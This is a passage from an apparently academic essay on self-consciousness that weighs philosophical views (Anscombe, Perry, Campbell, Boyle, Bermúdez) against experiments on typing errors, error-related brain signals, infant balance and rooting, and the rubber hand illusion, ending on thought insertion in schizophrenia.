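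Another possible difference is the use a person can make of the information. The cricket's signal affects its hearing and perhaps little else. The woman on the bus can use her knowledge that she is walking to decide to stop, tell a friend on the phone what she is doing, or give a reason for walking. This proposal suits Roessler and Schear because it explains the difference by what people can do with a signal, without requiring any further experience of oneself.

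### Knowing the aim and knowing the movement

Most of Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants could presumably have said at once that they were drawing a straight line, but few could have said how their hand was moving to do it. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, they knew what they were doing under one description but not under another. They did not steer the hand to the left intentionally under that description, so her account does not imply that they should have known they were doing it. The results fit less well with her starting point, that people know the position of their limbs without observation. People may have such knowledge, but what they see easily overrides it when the two conflict.

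Knowledge of one's aim therefore seems to have a different source from knowledge of one's exact movements. A person knows what she is trying to do because she has decided to do it, but her impression of how she is moving comes from motor commands, predictions, feedback and sight. To know that she is succeeding, she needs both kinds of knowledge. If the line on the screen had veered off by 30 degrees, the participants would have said only that they were trying to draw a straight line. McDowell made the same point about the man with the burst pipe.

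The division supports the philosophers of action about aims. Phenomenologists can accept it too, but they should not describe the bodily awareness that accompanies action as detailed or reliable. The division is also compatible with Rosenthal's view, since he expects people to be wrong about their own states sometimes. It does not refute the view that absorbed people are not aware of themselves at all, since the participants may have been aware only of the line.

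That last view would gain support if people worked out what they had been doing only afterwards. *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, from 2026, recorded electrical brain activity while people solved a sliding-block puzzle, and interrupted them with quizzes to find out which moves they were aware of. A signal over the frontal cortex, which began about 100 milliseconds before a move, was larger when people were aware of that move. Awareness therefore seems to depend partly on how an action begins. But people were less often aware of a move when the quiz came later, so memory also affects their answers. The experimenters compared short and long delays to check that forgetting did not explain the result.

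A better test of how people know their aims would be to ask them what they are doing while removing or falsifying the feedback. If they relied on observation, their answers should become slower, or drift towards what the false feedback shows, before they notice anything odd. If they relied on their intentions, they should still name their aim as quickly and accurately as before.

*Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements* comes close to such a test. People in virtual reality tried to draw straight lines while the virtual body they saw drew ellipses, and their own hands began to trace ellipses too. They reported feeling as if they were drawing ellipses, yet afterwards they said that they had drawn lines, as instructed. Seeing the ellipses seems to have influenced how the movement felt, while their intention seems to have determined what they thought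 they had done. But their report of having drawn lines was informal and retrospective, and they could have inferred it from the instructions.

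## Is noticing a mistake the same as attributing it to oneself?

Knowing what one is trying to do is not enough to know that one has failed. When the typist mutters "I've typed the wrong letter", she knows from her intention which letter it should have been, but she needs something else, such as a feeling in her finger or a look at the screen, to know that a different one came out. Her remark is therefore a harder case than the shop assistant's "I'm counting".

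A slip like hers can lead to four things:

1. She corrects it, for instance by pressing the backspace key.
2. She feels that something has gone wrong, perhaps before she knows what.
3. She judges "that was wrong".
4. She judges "I got it wrong".

Noticing a mistake and attributing it to oneself often occur together, but not always. An editor can judge a word wrong and correct it without having typed it. A typist can feel that she has hit the wrong key, then look up and find the word spelled correctly. A man who learns of a misprint in a letter he posted last week can judge that he got it wrong, although he felt nothing at the time.

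Only "I got it wrong" explicitly mentions the speaker. "That was wrong" may be about the word on the screen, and then the typist is not reflecting at all, or it may be about what she has just done, and then she is reflecting without saying "I". "I got it wrong" is always about her own action, so it is a case of reflection, but she need not find out who made the mistake. She has to ask whose slip it was if she only saw the wrong letter in a shared document, but not if she felt her finger slide onto the next key. Philosophers can agree on this and still disagree about whether she has already attributed the mistake to herself, in some more basic way, when she corrects it or feels that something is wrong.

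### The shopping list

Anscombe imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in his record, and he should change it. If the shopper's own list says "butter" and he has bought margarine, it would be absurd for him to cross out "butter" and write "margarine", because the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe calls this a mistake in performance, and the detective's a mistake in judgement.

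Philosophers usually say that the two lists differ in "direction of fit", because the basket has to fit the shopper's list and the detective's list has to fit the basket. Frost (2012) thinks this idea is hopeless, because it treats thinking and acting as mirror images of each other. Whoever is right, the example is useful here because margarine in the basket is a mistake only because this man set out to buy butter. In *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, Felix (2015) similarly describes slips as errors in which an agent violates her own governing intention.

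So when the shopper takes the mistake as his own, he not only records a fact about himself but acknowledges that he has not done what he set out to do, which gives him a reason to go back to the shop. The detective may know just as well that the basket is wrong, but that knowledge gives him no such reason. Similarly, Perry stopped his cart only when he realised that he was the one making a mess.

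However, a basket that doesn't match the list does not show that the shopper made a mistake. The shop may have run out of butter, or someone may have switched the packets at the till. To judge correctly that he got it wrong, he must know what he meant to buy, what he ended up with, and that he ended up with it because of something he did. His intention gives him knowledge only of what he meant to buy. He has to learn the rest in some other way, and he can be wrong about whose mistake it was.

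### What typists do and what they report

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump created such mistakes in 2010. Skilled typists typed words that appeared on a screen, and saw what they typed. Without telling them, the computer corrected some of their errors before displaying them, and inserted errors into some words that they had typed correctly. Logan and Crump measured how fast the typists typed, because people usually slow down after hitting a wrong key, and then questioned them about how they had done. In a second experiment, the typists judged each word immediately after typing it. The results were as follows:

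| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typing afterwards | What the typist usually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The error | Slower | An error |
| An error | The correct word | Slower | No error |
| The correct word | An error | No slower | An error |

The typists took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its errors, but their typing speed depended only on which keys they had pressed. Logan told Medical Xpress (2010) that the hands know about their own errors "even when the mind does not".

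In a third experiment, Logan and Crump warned the typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists became fairly good at recognising the inserted errors, though they still tended to take credit for the corrections. They must therefore have had some information about their own keystrokes that they could use in a judgement. Before the warning, they had assumed that whatever appeared on the screen was theirs, which is normally a safe assumption.

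When a typist took the blame for an inserted error, she correctly noticed that the word contained a wrong letter but was mistaken about who had put it there. This is an error through misidentification, like that of people who took an experimenter's hand on a television screen for their own. In Anscombe's terms, the typist was in the detective's position, because her performance was faultless but her record of it was wrong. When the computer corrected an error of hers, she had made a mistake in performance and then made one in judgement, by thinking she had typed the word correctly.

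Logan's remark about the hands goes beyond the results. Typists might slow down without detecting anything, because a finger that has strayed to the wrong key may take longer to reach the next one. Also, a typist who reported no error may have sensed one, seen the correct word and decided that she had imagined it. The experiments separate her judgement from her typing speed, but they do not show what she felt before she made that judgement.

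Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, looked for typists who corrected errors without being aware of it. They played people words of seven or eight letters, gave them 1.8 seconds to type each one, and then asked whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected. In the first study, typists used the backspace key in 900 of the words they got wrong, and in 173 of these, or 19 per cent, they reported no error. In the second study, people had to type out their answers so that they could not press the wrong button by accident, and the figure fell to 10 per cent. When someone had used the backspace but denied making an error, the researchers also asked whether they had tried to correct one. In 61 per cent of these cases they still said no.

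Pinet and Nozari considered whether people had merely forgotten their corrections by the end of the word. People remember the beginning and end of a list best, so forgetting should have been most common for corrections in the middle of the word, but it wasn't. This argument is not very strong, since remembering a keystroke may not be like remembering an item on a list. People also claimed to have corrected an error on 825 trials on which they had never touched the backspace, so some of the unreported corrections are probably careless answers too. But it would be surprising if all of them were. If even a few were not, a person can delete a letter and replace it without judging that anything was wrong, let alone that she got it wrong.

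### Brain signals after an error

Two electrical signals on the scalp usually follow a mistake in a fast task. The error-related negativity is strongest over the front and middle of the head and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. The error positivity is strongest further back and peaks after 200 to 500 milliseconds.

To find out which of them goes with awareness, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, used a task in which people often make mistakes without noticing. A circle flashed to one side of the screen, and 15 students had to look immediately to the opposite side. A sudden flash attracts the eyes, so the students often glanced at the circle first. After each trial, they pressed a key if they thought they had done so. They missed about 60 per cent of these errors, although their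 eyes then moved to the correct side almost every time. These corrections were faster for unnoticed errors, coming after 200 milliseconds on average, compared with 314 for noticed ones.

The early signal was about as large for unnoticed errors as for noticed ones, but the later signal was much larger when people noticed. People also slowed down only after errors they had noticed. Their next correct eye movement took 349 milliseconds to begin, compared with 321 after an unnoticed error and 323 overall. Logan and Crump's typists, by contrast, slowed down after errors they did not report. Slowing after an error therefore cannot be a general sign that someone is aware of it, and it may have different causes in the two tasks.

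Later studies have more consistently confirmed that the later signal is linked to awareness than that the early signal is independent of it. Some found a larger early signal for errors that people noticed. Wessel reviewed thirteen studies in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* and suggested that those finding no difference may have tested too few people. When Orr and Hester pooled brain scans from 56 people, they found more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the probable source of the early signal, for errors that people noticed. One of the studies they pooled had originally found no such difference.

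The early signal does not seem to be necessary for awareness of an error. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked people to press the key assigned to the middle letter in a row. The letters on either side always belonged to a different key, so anyone who pressed that key had made a mistake. On a third of trials a mask hid the middle letter completely, so people could know that they had pressed a wrong key without knowing which key was right. They recognised 82 per cent of these errors, and showed the later signal but not the early one. This result comes from the 21 participants who were good at noticing such errors and excludes the 12 who were not. It also depends on which correct answers the errors are compared with, since a small difference appeared when Dumsky and colleagues used another set.

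These people seem to have worked out from a learned rule that they were wrong. Many psychologists now think that awareness of an error generally depends on adding up evidence. According to *Error awareness and the insula*, this evidence can include conflict between two responses, unexpected sensations in the limbs and changes in the heartbeat, as well as the outcome itself. In *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, Steinhauser and Yeung treat detecting an error as deciding that the evidence has passed some internal threshold. This may explain why people can feel that something has gone wrong before they can say what. But on this account the evidence shows only that an action turned out worse than the person intended, and it need not include any thought about who she is.

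### Infants who search longer when they are right

If such signals were a basic form of self-attribution, it would make sense to look for them in babies, who cannot yet say "I". Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, hid a toy in one of two boxes while 29 infants aged 18 months watched. After a delay, each infant pointed to a box and could search it. Infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box, even though the toy was in a hidden pocket they could not reach. In another experiment, 22 infants received a box they could not open, and could either ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. They asked for help more often when their first choice had been right. Both effects appeared only when the delay was three seconds, short enough for the infants to remember where the toy was.

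Goupil and Kouider also recorded brain activity in 12-month-olds who looked towards a face that flashed briefly on one side of a screen. When the face was visible for long enough, looking the wrong way produced a signal like the adults' early one, but after about 400 milliseconds instead of 100. They did not find the later signal that accompanies awareness in adults, but the infants' eye movements may have hidden it.

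Goupil and Kouider conclude that infants monitor the accuracy of their own decisions. The infants did behave differently when they were wrong, without anyone telling them. But an infant who stops searching may only be less sure that the toy is in the box, which is a doubt about the toy. Goupil and Kouider argue that searching depended on more than the strength of the infant's memory, because it did not simply decline with longer delays. Even so, an infant can assess how good its information is without thinking of the information as its own.

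The brain signal is no clearer. Goupil and Kouider mention that infants of six and nine months produce a similar one when they see the wrong number of objects, even though they have made no mistake. Asking for help is the most suggestive behaviour. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) interpret infants' turning to a parent as communicating their own uncertainty. This comes closer to "I don't know" than searching does, although the infant may be asking only where the toy is.

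### Is the signal about the person or the outcome?

On one reading, a person who responds to an error already takes it as her own in a primitive way, and "I got it wrong" puts this into words. On the other, she responds only to the outcome, and she attributes the mistake to herself only when she thinks about who made it.

The brain responds differently to people's own errors than to other errors, which seems to favour the view that noticing a mistake involves attributing it to oneself. In *Violating body movement semantics*, Padrao, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2015) gave 18 people a virtual body that moved as they did while they reached quickly for one of two buttons. On 64 trials, the virtual hand went the wrong way although the person's own hand had gone the right way. Real errors produced the usual early signal, at about 100 milliseconds. The virtual hand's errors produced a different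 signal, at about 350 to 400 milliseconds, which was missing when nine of the same people later simply watched recordings of the movements. The brain therefore distinguishes errors a person makes from errors that only appear to be hers.

The difference may simply reflect when the information arrives. A person's motor system can compare the movement it has ordered with the movement required before she sees anything, much as in the comparator model, but she has to see the virtual hand's error to detect it. *Not all errors are alike* found the same pattern in people making music together. The brain's response to a player's own wrong note began before the note sounded, while the response to a partner's wrong note came more than 200 milliseconds after it. Heldmann, Rüsseler and Münte (2008), in *Internal and external information in error processing*, found that feedback about an error produced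 an error signal only when people could not already tell that they had made one. The brain seems to respond to whatever first reveals an error.

Steinhauser and Kiesel (2011), in *Performance monitoring and the causal attribution of errors*, come closest to testing the two readings against each other. They ask whether a pianist's brain responds differently when she strikes the wrong key and when the piano is out of tune. In their experiment, 28 people pressed keys to classify letters, and on about one trial in ten a hidden wedge blocked the keys. Both mistakes and blocked keys produced an early negative brain signal followed by a positive one. But people slowed down only after their own mistakes, taking 433 milliseconds to respond compared with 420 after a correct answer. After a blocked key, distracting letters misled them more often, as if they were making less effort.

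This suggests that the early signals mark any failure, while later adjustments depend on its cause. But the experimenters had told people that the keys would sometimes jam, so participants may have thought "that wasn't me" whenever it happened. If so, their adjustments followed from that judgement and do not show that anything more basic came before it.

The evidence therefore favours the view that the early signals concern the outcome. The typists' slowing is a better candidate for primitive self-attribution, because it depended on what they had done rather than on what they saw. But like the cricket's signal, or the unconscious registration that Sá Pereira describes, the slowing could be specific to a typist's own errors without representing them as hers. To count as self-attribution, the slowing should at least affect what she does in ways that depend on the mistake being hers.

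An experiment could test this by making a person's own errors look the same as a computer's. A letter flashes up too briefly for her to be sure of it, and she presses one of two keys. Half a second later, the screen shows the letter again, along with the key the computer registered. Sometimes she misread the letter and pressed the wrong key, and sometimes she pressed the right key but the computer registered the other. In both cases she learns of the error at the same moment and from the same display, so she can tell whose it was only by knowing which key she pressed. On some other trials, the computer would register the right key when she pressed the wrong one, to show how much of her brain's response is just surprise at seeing a key she did not press.

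Suppose a participant types letters on a keyboard that sometimes malfunctions. After each failure, she could choose to see the next letter for longer, which would help if the mistake was hers, or to reset the keyboard, which would help if it was not. The experimenter would only occasionally ask who had made the mistake. If she chose the right remedy even on trials where she answered the question wrongly, she would be treating some errors as her own without judging that they were. If she chose correctly only when she answered correctly, the simpler explanation would be that she takes a mistake as her own by thinking "I got it wrong". The error signals could also be compared. If they concern only the outcome, they should be the same for both kinds of failure after controlling for surprise.

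## Does seeing from a point of view include awareness of the one who sees?

A typist sees a cup to the left of her screen, near enough to pick up. A colleague across the desk sees the same cup from behind, on his right and out of reach. "Left" and "near enough" depend on the typist as much as on the cup, although she is thinking only about the cup. The American psychologist James Gibson believed that she also perceives herself in seeing the cup. Rochat and Striano (2000) quote him: "One perceives the environment and coperceives oneself."

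### What vision tells people about themselves

Physiologists used to divide the senses into those that inform an animal about the outside world, such as sight, and those that inform it about its own body, such as the balance organs and the receptors in muscles and joints. Gibson thought that sight informs an animal about both.

As a woman walks down a corridor, the walls and floor stream outwards from the point she is heading for and past the edges of her view. If she sways backwards, the scene contracts slightly. Each movement of her head produces its own pattern of flow, so she can tell from the pattern how she is moving. Her view has edges, where her nose, cheeks and eye sockets hide part of the corridor, and these stay with her wherever she turns. She also sees what things allow her to do, which Gibson called their affordances. A step she can climb may be too high for a toddler, so when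 she sees that she can climb it, she picks up something about her own legs. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later called the self that people perceive in this way the "ecological self".

The information can be precise. Suppose the woman walks at 1.5 metres per second towards a door 1 metre wide. From 6 metres away, the door takes up about 1/6 of a radian of her view (nearly 10 degrees), and this angle is growing by 1/24 of a radian per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 4 seconds, the time she will take to reach the door. She can get this answer without knowing the door's width, its distance or her own speed.

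But she would get the same figures if she stood still and someone wheeled the door towards her. The growth of the image depends on how she and the door move relative to each other. It shows that *she* is moving only on the assumption that the surroundings are at rest, which is nearly always true of a whole corridor.

### When the surroundings move

The assumption fails for a passenger in a stationary train who sees the train alongside pull out. She feels her own train start to move the other way. She doesn't work this out, and the feeling usually lasts until she sees the platform. Allison, Howard and Zacher (1999), in *Effect of field size, head motion, and rotational velocity on roll vection*, produced a stronger illusion by seating people in a fixed chair and rotating a furnished room around them. Eighty per cent of them felt that they were turning through complete circles, as if doing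 a cartwheel.

In 1973 J. R. Lishman and David Lee reported experiments with adults in a room whose walls and ceiling could swing over a fixed floor. When signals from sight and the mechanical senses conflicted about whether a person was moving, her perception usually followed sight. Lee and Aronson (1974), in *Visual proprioceptive control of standing in human infants*, used such a room with seven infants aged 13 to 16 months, who had been walking for 1 to 22 weeks. Each infant stood facing the end wall while an experimenter swung the room 94 centimetres forwards or backwards in about two and a half seconds.

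If the room moves away from an infant, he sees what he would see if he were swaying backwards. An infant who uses sight to keep his balance should therefore lean forwards to compensate, and may fall. On 82 per cent of the 92 trials, the infants moved in the same direction as the room. They swayed on 26 per cent, staggered on 23 per cent and fell over on 33 per cent. On two trials they moved only in the opposite direction. In the three minutes of play beforehand, the seven infants had fallen only once between them. Dodging an approaching wall cannot fully explain these results, because the infants also fell forwards when the wall moved away.

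So infants use visual information about their own movement before they can say "I", and without reflecting on how they are moving. They seem to learn some of this skill, since Anderson (2019) reports that when the surroundings move at the edges of their view, infants who can crawl adjust their posture more than those who can't. However, the falls show only that the information affected the infants' balance. People constantly correct their posture without noticing, so the infants may not have felt themselves swaying backwards.

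The passenger, by contrast, certainly has an experience, and it is mistaken because *she* is not moving. One could conclude that her experience represents her as moving, and so that seeing includes awareness of the one who sees.

### A point of view without a viewer

Perry had an answer to this argument. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), he imagined the Z-landers, a people who never leave Z-land and never hear about the weather anywhere else. When a Z-lander sees rain, she thinks "it's raining" and fetches an umbrella. Whether her thought is true depends on the weather in Z-land, not elsewhere. But nothing in her thought stands for Z-land, and nothing needs to, because all the rain she sees falls there and she uses her umbrella there. She would need to think "it's raining *here*" only if, for example, she began telephoning friends abroad.

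The passenger's experience might likewise present movement without presenting anyone who moves, and still be false because of what she is doing. So whether an experience is true can depend on the perceiver even if the experience doesn't represent her.

John Campbell drew a similar distinction in *Past, Space, and Self* (1994). "To the left" can be a monadic notion, which applies to the cup alone, or a relational one, which relates the cup to somebody. The typist needs only the monadic notion to reach in the right direction. She needs the relational one to tell her colleague "it's on your right", because she must understand that the cup is both on her left and on his right. Campbell treats "heavy" and "within reach" similarly. A child may leave heavy boxes alone without thinking that they are too heavy *for her*. The same could be true of Gibson's affordances, since a step can look climbable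 to a woman because of the length of her legs without her being aware of them.

Hauser (2025), in *Explicit self-representation and immunity to error through misidentification*, uses bats to show how a perceiver that was not represented in its own perception can come to represent itself. If a bat hears an echo 12 milliseconds after it calls, whatever reflected the sound is about 2 metres from the bat. The bat need not represent itself to use this distance, because the echo comes through its own ears and guides only its own flight. The bat also has a map of its surroundings, which doesn't change as it flies. To enter a tree on the map, the bat has to add its own position. If it is 30 metres north of its roost and the tree is 2 metres further north, the tree is 32 metres north of the roost. In Hauser's terms, the bat has made explicit something that had been tacit, and it can't have confused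 itself with another bat, because no other bat's echoes went into the calculation.

The bat's map can also include the bat itself as one individual among several. Ray (2025) found that some hippocampal neurons in bats living in a colony encode the position and direction of the bat itself and of others. But a car's navigation system also marks the car's position among other objects, and nobody thinks that it is self-conscious. A mark on a map is useful only to someone who treats it as her own position and steers accordingly. Adding a second mark to identify the first as hers wouldn't help, because she would have to recognize that the second mark was about her too.

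Hauser accepts that representation has to rest on practical know-how that doesn't itself represent anything. Here Hauser also disagrees with Ismael, who explained immunity to error through misidentification by the move from experience into thought. Hauser objects that introspection involves no such move, since a person who introspects is already dealing with thoughts. The person introspecting makes explicit her practical grasp that the thoughts she experiences are all hers, which she shows by fitting them together.

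Seeing from a point of view does not require awareness of the one who sees. It may still include such awareness in people, who move so easily between "on the left" and "on my left" that they rarely notice the difference.

### Feeling one's crossed legs

Bodily awareness seems more likely than sight to include awareness of the perceiver, because a person seems to feel herself and not just the things around her. On Cassam's view, the sister on the sofa who feels her crossed legs with her eyes shut is aware of her body as a physical object.

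Boyle (2018), in *Sartre on Bodily Transparency*, argues that being aware of one's body as an object is not the most basic way of being aware of it. A man who wakes before dawn and gropes for his glasses discovers that they are *there*. Where "there" is depends on where his hand is, but he doesn't find his hand first and then work out where the glasses are. Sartre describes effort and tiredness in the same way. Someone lifting a glass feels the heaviness of the glass, and to a tired walker the road looks endless. In Sartre's terms, they are positionally conscious of the glass or the road, and only nonpositionally conscious of their bodies. They can turn their attention to a hand or an aching leg, but then they are reflecting.

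The sister's case fits this description badly, since she is lying still and reaching for nothing, yet she can tell how her legs are arranged. Boyle accepts that people can know such things without observing themselves, and that what they know is then about the body as an object. He therefore revises Sartre's regress argument about the body, to show that this knowledge depends on something more basic:

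1. To be aware of her body as an object, a person must understand it as a material thing located in space.
2. She can understand what it is for a thing to be in space only because things appear to her as here or there, within reach or out of reach.
3. Things can appear to her in this way only if she has some awareness of her body.
4. If this awareness also presented her body as an object, it would require a still more basic awareness, and so on without end.

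The most basic bodily awareness, he concludes, does not present the body as an object.

Campbell's distinction creates a difficulty for the third step. If "there" and "within reach" can guide a hand without representing the body, perhaps they require only a body with working nerves, and no awareness of that body. Boyle discusses the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Christina, who lost the feedback from her muscles and joints and could not stand or perform routine actions without carefully watching herself. She could still see things as on her left or above her, and Boyle takes this to show that bodily awareness has several sources, some of which she kept. Someone who follows Campbell can say that she kept her eyes and a lifetime's practice in using them. Boyle needs a further reason to call what remained awareness, as he did in his argument about "this cat".

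### Is there a feeling of ownership?

The sister also takes the legs to be hers. Philosophers disagree about whether she feels ownership of them in addition to warmth, pressure and position.

Michael Martin thinks that to feel an itch is already to feel it as somewhere within one's own body, so nothing further has to mark the itching place as one's own. José Luis Bermúdez wants to do without even this felt relation to one's own body. On his account, there are bodily sensations, which present a body with boundaries, and judgements such as "these legs are mine", but any feeling of "mineness" before the judgement is a philosophical fiction.

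Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, replies that phenomenologists never took the sense of ownership to be a separate feeling. They hold that it is part of how a person feels her posture and movements from the inside. Barry Dainton had objected that if one took away all of somebody's thoughts, perceptions and sensations, no feeling of being oneself would remain. Gallagher can agree, since he does not think the sense of ownership exists in addition to these experiences.

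After these concessions it is hard to say what Gallagher and Bermúdez still disagree about. Gallagher believes that the sister experiences the legs as hers before she makes any judgement, but Bermúdez could accept that she feels them in a way that would lead her to judge them hers as soon as the question arose. Her ordinary experience on the sofa wouldn't settle the matter. It would help to know whether a person can feel a limb from the inside without feeling it as hers, as some patients report. Gallagher infers from such reports that the sense of ownership is normal but not essential to all experience. If he is right, phenomenologists can't use ownership to defend the ubiquity claim.

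### Newborns and their own touch

Philippe Rochat thinks that infants distinguish themselves from their surroundings from birth. The evidence comes from rooting, the reflex in which a baby turns open-mouthed towards a touch on the cheek. Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential rooting response by neonates*, compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when they happened to touch their own cheek and when an experimenter touched it with a finger. The newborns responded more to the experimenter's touch, as Georgie and colleagues also report, but the four-week-olds responded more to their own.

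Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, ran a similar test on 27 preterm babies. They expected the babies to respond more strongly to the experimenter's touch, as Rochat's newborns had, but the babies responded more strongly to their own hand. The babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues 35.7 per cent of the time when their own hand touched them, and 24.9 per cent of the time when the experimenter's finger did. Three other measures of rooting showed no significant difference.

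Touraton and colleagues still conclude that preterm babies can tell their own touch from someone else's. A greater response to either touch would show that babies respond to *some* difference between the two, but it may not be the difference between self and other. The experimenter tapped the corner of the mouth with a fingertip, whereas she slid the baby's hand outwards along the cheek. The babies did not move their own hands, so they could not have recognised the touch by predicting the result of their own movement. They could have responded to being touched on the hand and the cheek at once. The result is also shaky, because the team added ten babies after the first nineteen had given a borderline result, which makes a chance finding more likely.

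Other researchers have asked whether infants connect what they feel with what they see. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a study by Maria Laura Filippetti in which newborns watched a video of another baby's face being stroked with a paintbrush. They looked longer when someone stroked their own face at the same time, but not when the video was upside down. Filippetti concedes that this doesn't prove that they identified with the face on the screen. *Cortical signatures of visual body representation develop in human infancy* describes a study in which infants watched a video of a hand being stroked. In eight-month-olds, the brain's visual response was stronger when an experimenter stroked them in time with the video, unless the hand's posture didn't match theirs. Four-month-olds showed no such effect. Infants evidently come to treat a seen body that matches what they feel as special,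 but none of these studies shows that they take it to be theirs.

### The rubber hand

Adults can at least say whether a hand seems to be theirs. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, a person looks at a rubber hand while her own hand is hidden, and an experimenter strokes both with a brush. If the strokes coincide, many people say that they feel the brush on the rubber hand and that it seems to be their own. When they point to where their real hand is, they often point slightly too close to the rubber one. The effect is weaker if the strokes come at different times. Most psychologists have concluded that the sense of ownership arises when the brain combines sight, touch and the felt position of the limbs.

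Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, suspect that suggestion plays a large part in the illusion. Some people readily experience what a situation leads them to expect, such as their arm rising by itself when a hypnotist says it is. Among the 353 people tested, the more hypnotisable ones reported a stronger illusion, and hypnotisability explained about 9 per cent of the variation in answers. The team also tried to change expectations by telling some people that strokes out of step would work better, but the instructions did not do so reliably, so the experiment could not show that expectations cause the illusion.

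Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. Hypnotisable people had also given higher ratings when the strokes were out of step, and subtracting these ratings removed the link between hypnotisability and the illusion. Even the least hypnotisable quarter reported the illusion. They think suggestion can't explain why, in other studies, the illusion faded gradually as the delay between the strokes grew and vanished beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds.

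Lush and Seth (2022) reply to that critique that the subtraction removes too much. People expect a stronger illusion when the strokes coincide, so the two conditions differ in what people expect as well as in what they feel. Participants who are not hypnotisable might meet the expectation by giving a higher rating. Lush and Seth have a point about the subtraction, but their own explanation has become harder to test, because it now allows expectation to affect people whether or not they are suggestible. The timing evidence is the best argument for Ehrsson's side, but it isn't conclusive, because people may stop expecting the illusion at about the same delay at which they start to notice that the strokes are out of step.

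Later work has not ended the dispute. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) takes Ehrsson's side. In *Trust me, you are there* (2026), Frisco, Bruno and Romano found that misleading verbal information shifted where people felt their hand to be, but that people felt a virtual hand was part of their body only after the illusion itself. But information about where a hand is gives people little reason to expect that another hand will feel like theirs. The preregistered experiment planned in *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* is a more direct test. It would suggest to highly responsive people that they will feel the reverse of the usual pattern.

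The ratings also bear on whether ownership is a separate feeling. On a scale from −3 to 3, Lush's participants gave average scores of 1.9 and 1.2 to two statements about feeling the touch on the rubber hand, but only 0.7 to "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". Boyle had argued that in the illusion people basically feel the touch of the brush they see, and add the claim about whose hand it is when they reflect. The scores fit his reading quite well, but they also fit Bermúdez's, since he could say that people feel a touch in an odd place and then judge, with less confidence, that the hand is theirs. Either way, people are answering questions about a hand in plain view, so we can learn little from their answers about how they feel their own hands when they aren't thinking about them.

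### Where to draw the line

Information about the perceiver clearly guides what people do from an early age, without reflection. Whether this counts as self-consciousness depends on how much we take the term to require.

*How Primitive is Self-Consciousness?* (Meeks, 2001) describes two fairly undemanding conditions that Bermúdez sets for self-consciousness. A state must bear immediately on action, and it must be no accident that the state is about the creature that has it. Awareness of one's own posture meets both conditions, since a creature can be aware in this way only of its own body. Bermúdez therefore credits even creatures without language with a primitive self-consciousness.

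Meeks objects that such a state could not represent anything, because representing requires being capable of error. A state with no separate part that stands for the subject could go wrong only by getting the subject wrong, and the second condition rules that out. The objection fails because such a state can also be wrong about other things, as the Z-lander example shows. A Z-lander who takes the spray from a hose for rain is wrong about the weather without mistaking another country for Z-land.

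A more serious problem is that the conditions exclude very little. Meeks points out that even a hungry lobster does not eat itself. Rochat and Striano accept a similar consequence of Gibson's view, that any organism that perceives and acts flexibly in pursuit of goals also perceives itself. One can use the words this way, but the existence claim then becomes trivial, because nobody in the dispute denies that lobsters avoid eating themselves. Campbell's relational notion suggests a much higher standard, on which a creature must understand that what is on its left may be on another's right. This standard would exclude the infants in the moving room, and perhaps the typist whenever she simply reaches for her cup.

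A standard between these two seems right, and it can combine the two features that may separate the woman on the bus from the singing cricket. A creature must consciously experience what the information conveys. It must also be able to use the information for more than one fixed response, in ways that make sense only because the information is about that creature. Mach could have drawn many conclusions about the shabby pedagogue he saw, but he had no reason to straighten his own coat.

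The passenger meets this standard. Because she feels that she is moving, she may sit down or steady her coffee without first having to observe herself or pick anyone out. Her case gives the existence claim some support, even if nothing in her visual experience stands for her. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that the self must appear in the experience itself, but Perry's argument suggests that an experience can guide a person's actions without that.

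Newborns have not been shown to meet this condition, since rooting is a single reflex. The infants in the moving room are harder to judge. Leaning to keep one's balance is also a single response, but Lee and Aronson had to cut the session short for three of the seven because of their distress, which they blamed on the infants' unsteadiness. If an infant who had fallen several times then held on to his mother or refused to stand up, he would be using what he felt for something other than balance.

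## Can people be wrong about whose thought, movement or limb it is?

The passenger on the stationary train is wrong about whether she is moving, but she never wonders who seems to be moving. Some patients, however, notice a thought, a movement or a touch and say that it belongs to somebody else. If they know that it is occurring and are wrong only about whose it is, they have misidentified its owner. In that case, healthy people might also be identifying themselves whenever they say "I'm in pain", but so reliably that they never notice. Shoemaker's regress argument would still show that some self-knowledge involves no identification, but introspection, the best example, would no longer be one.

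### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

People with thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, believe that some of the thoughts they are having are not their own. *The Subjective Perspective in Introspection* (Salje 2016) quotes several of them. One looked out of the window and thought that the garden looked nice, but then the thoughts of the broadcaster Eamonn Andrews came into her mind, as if he were flashing pictures onto a screen. The law professor Elyn Saks remembered having ideas that she "instinctively knew" were not hers but had been put in her head by houses. Others were less certain, such as a man who would notice some odd little thought, wonder whether it was his and decide that it was not.

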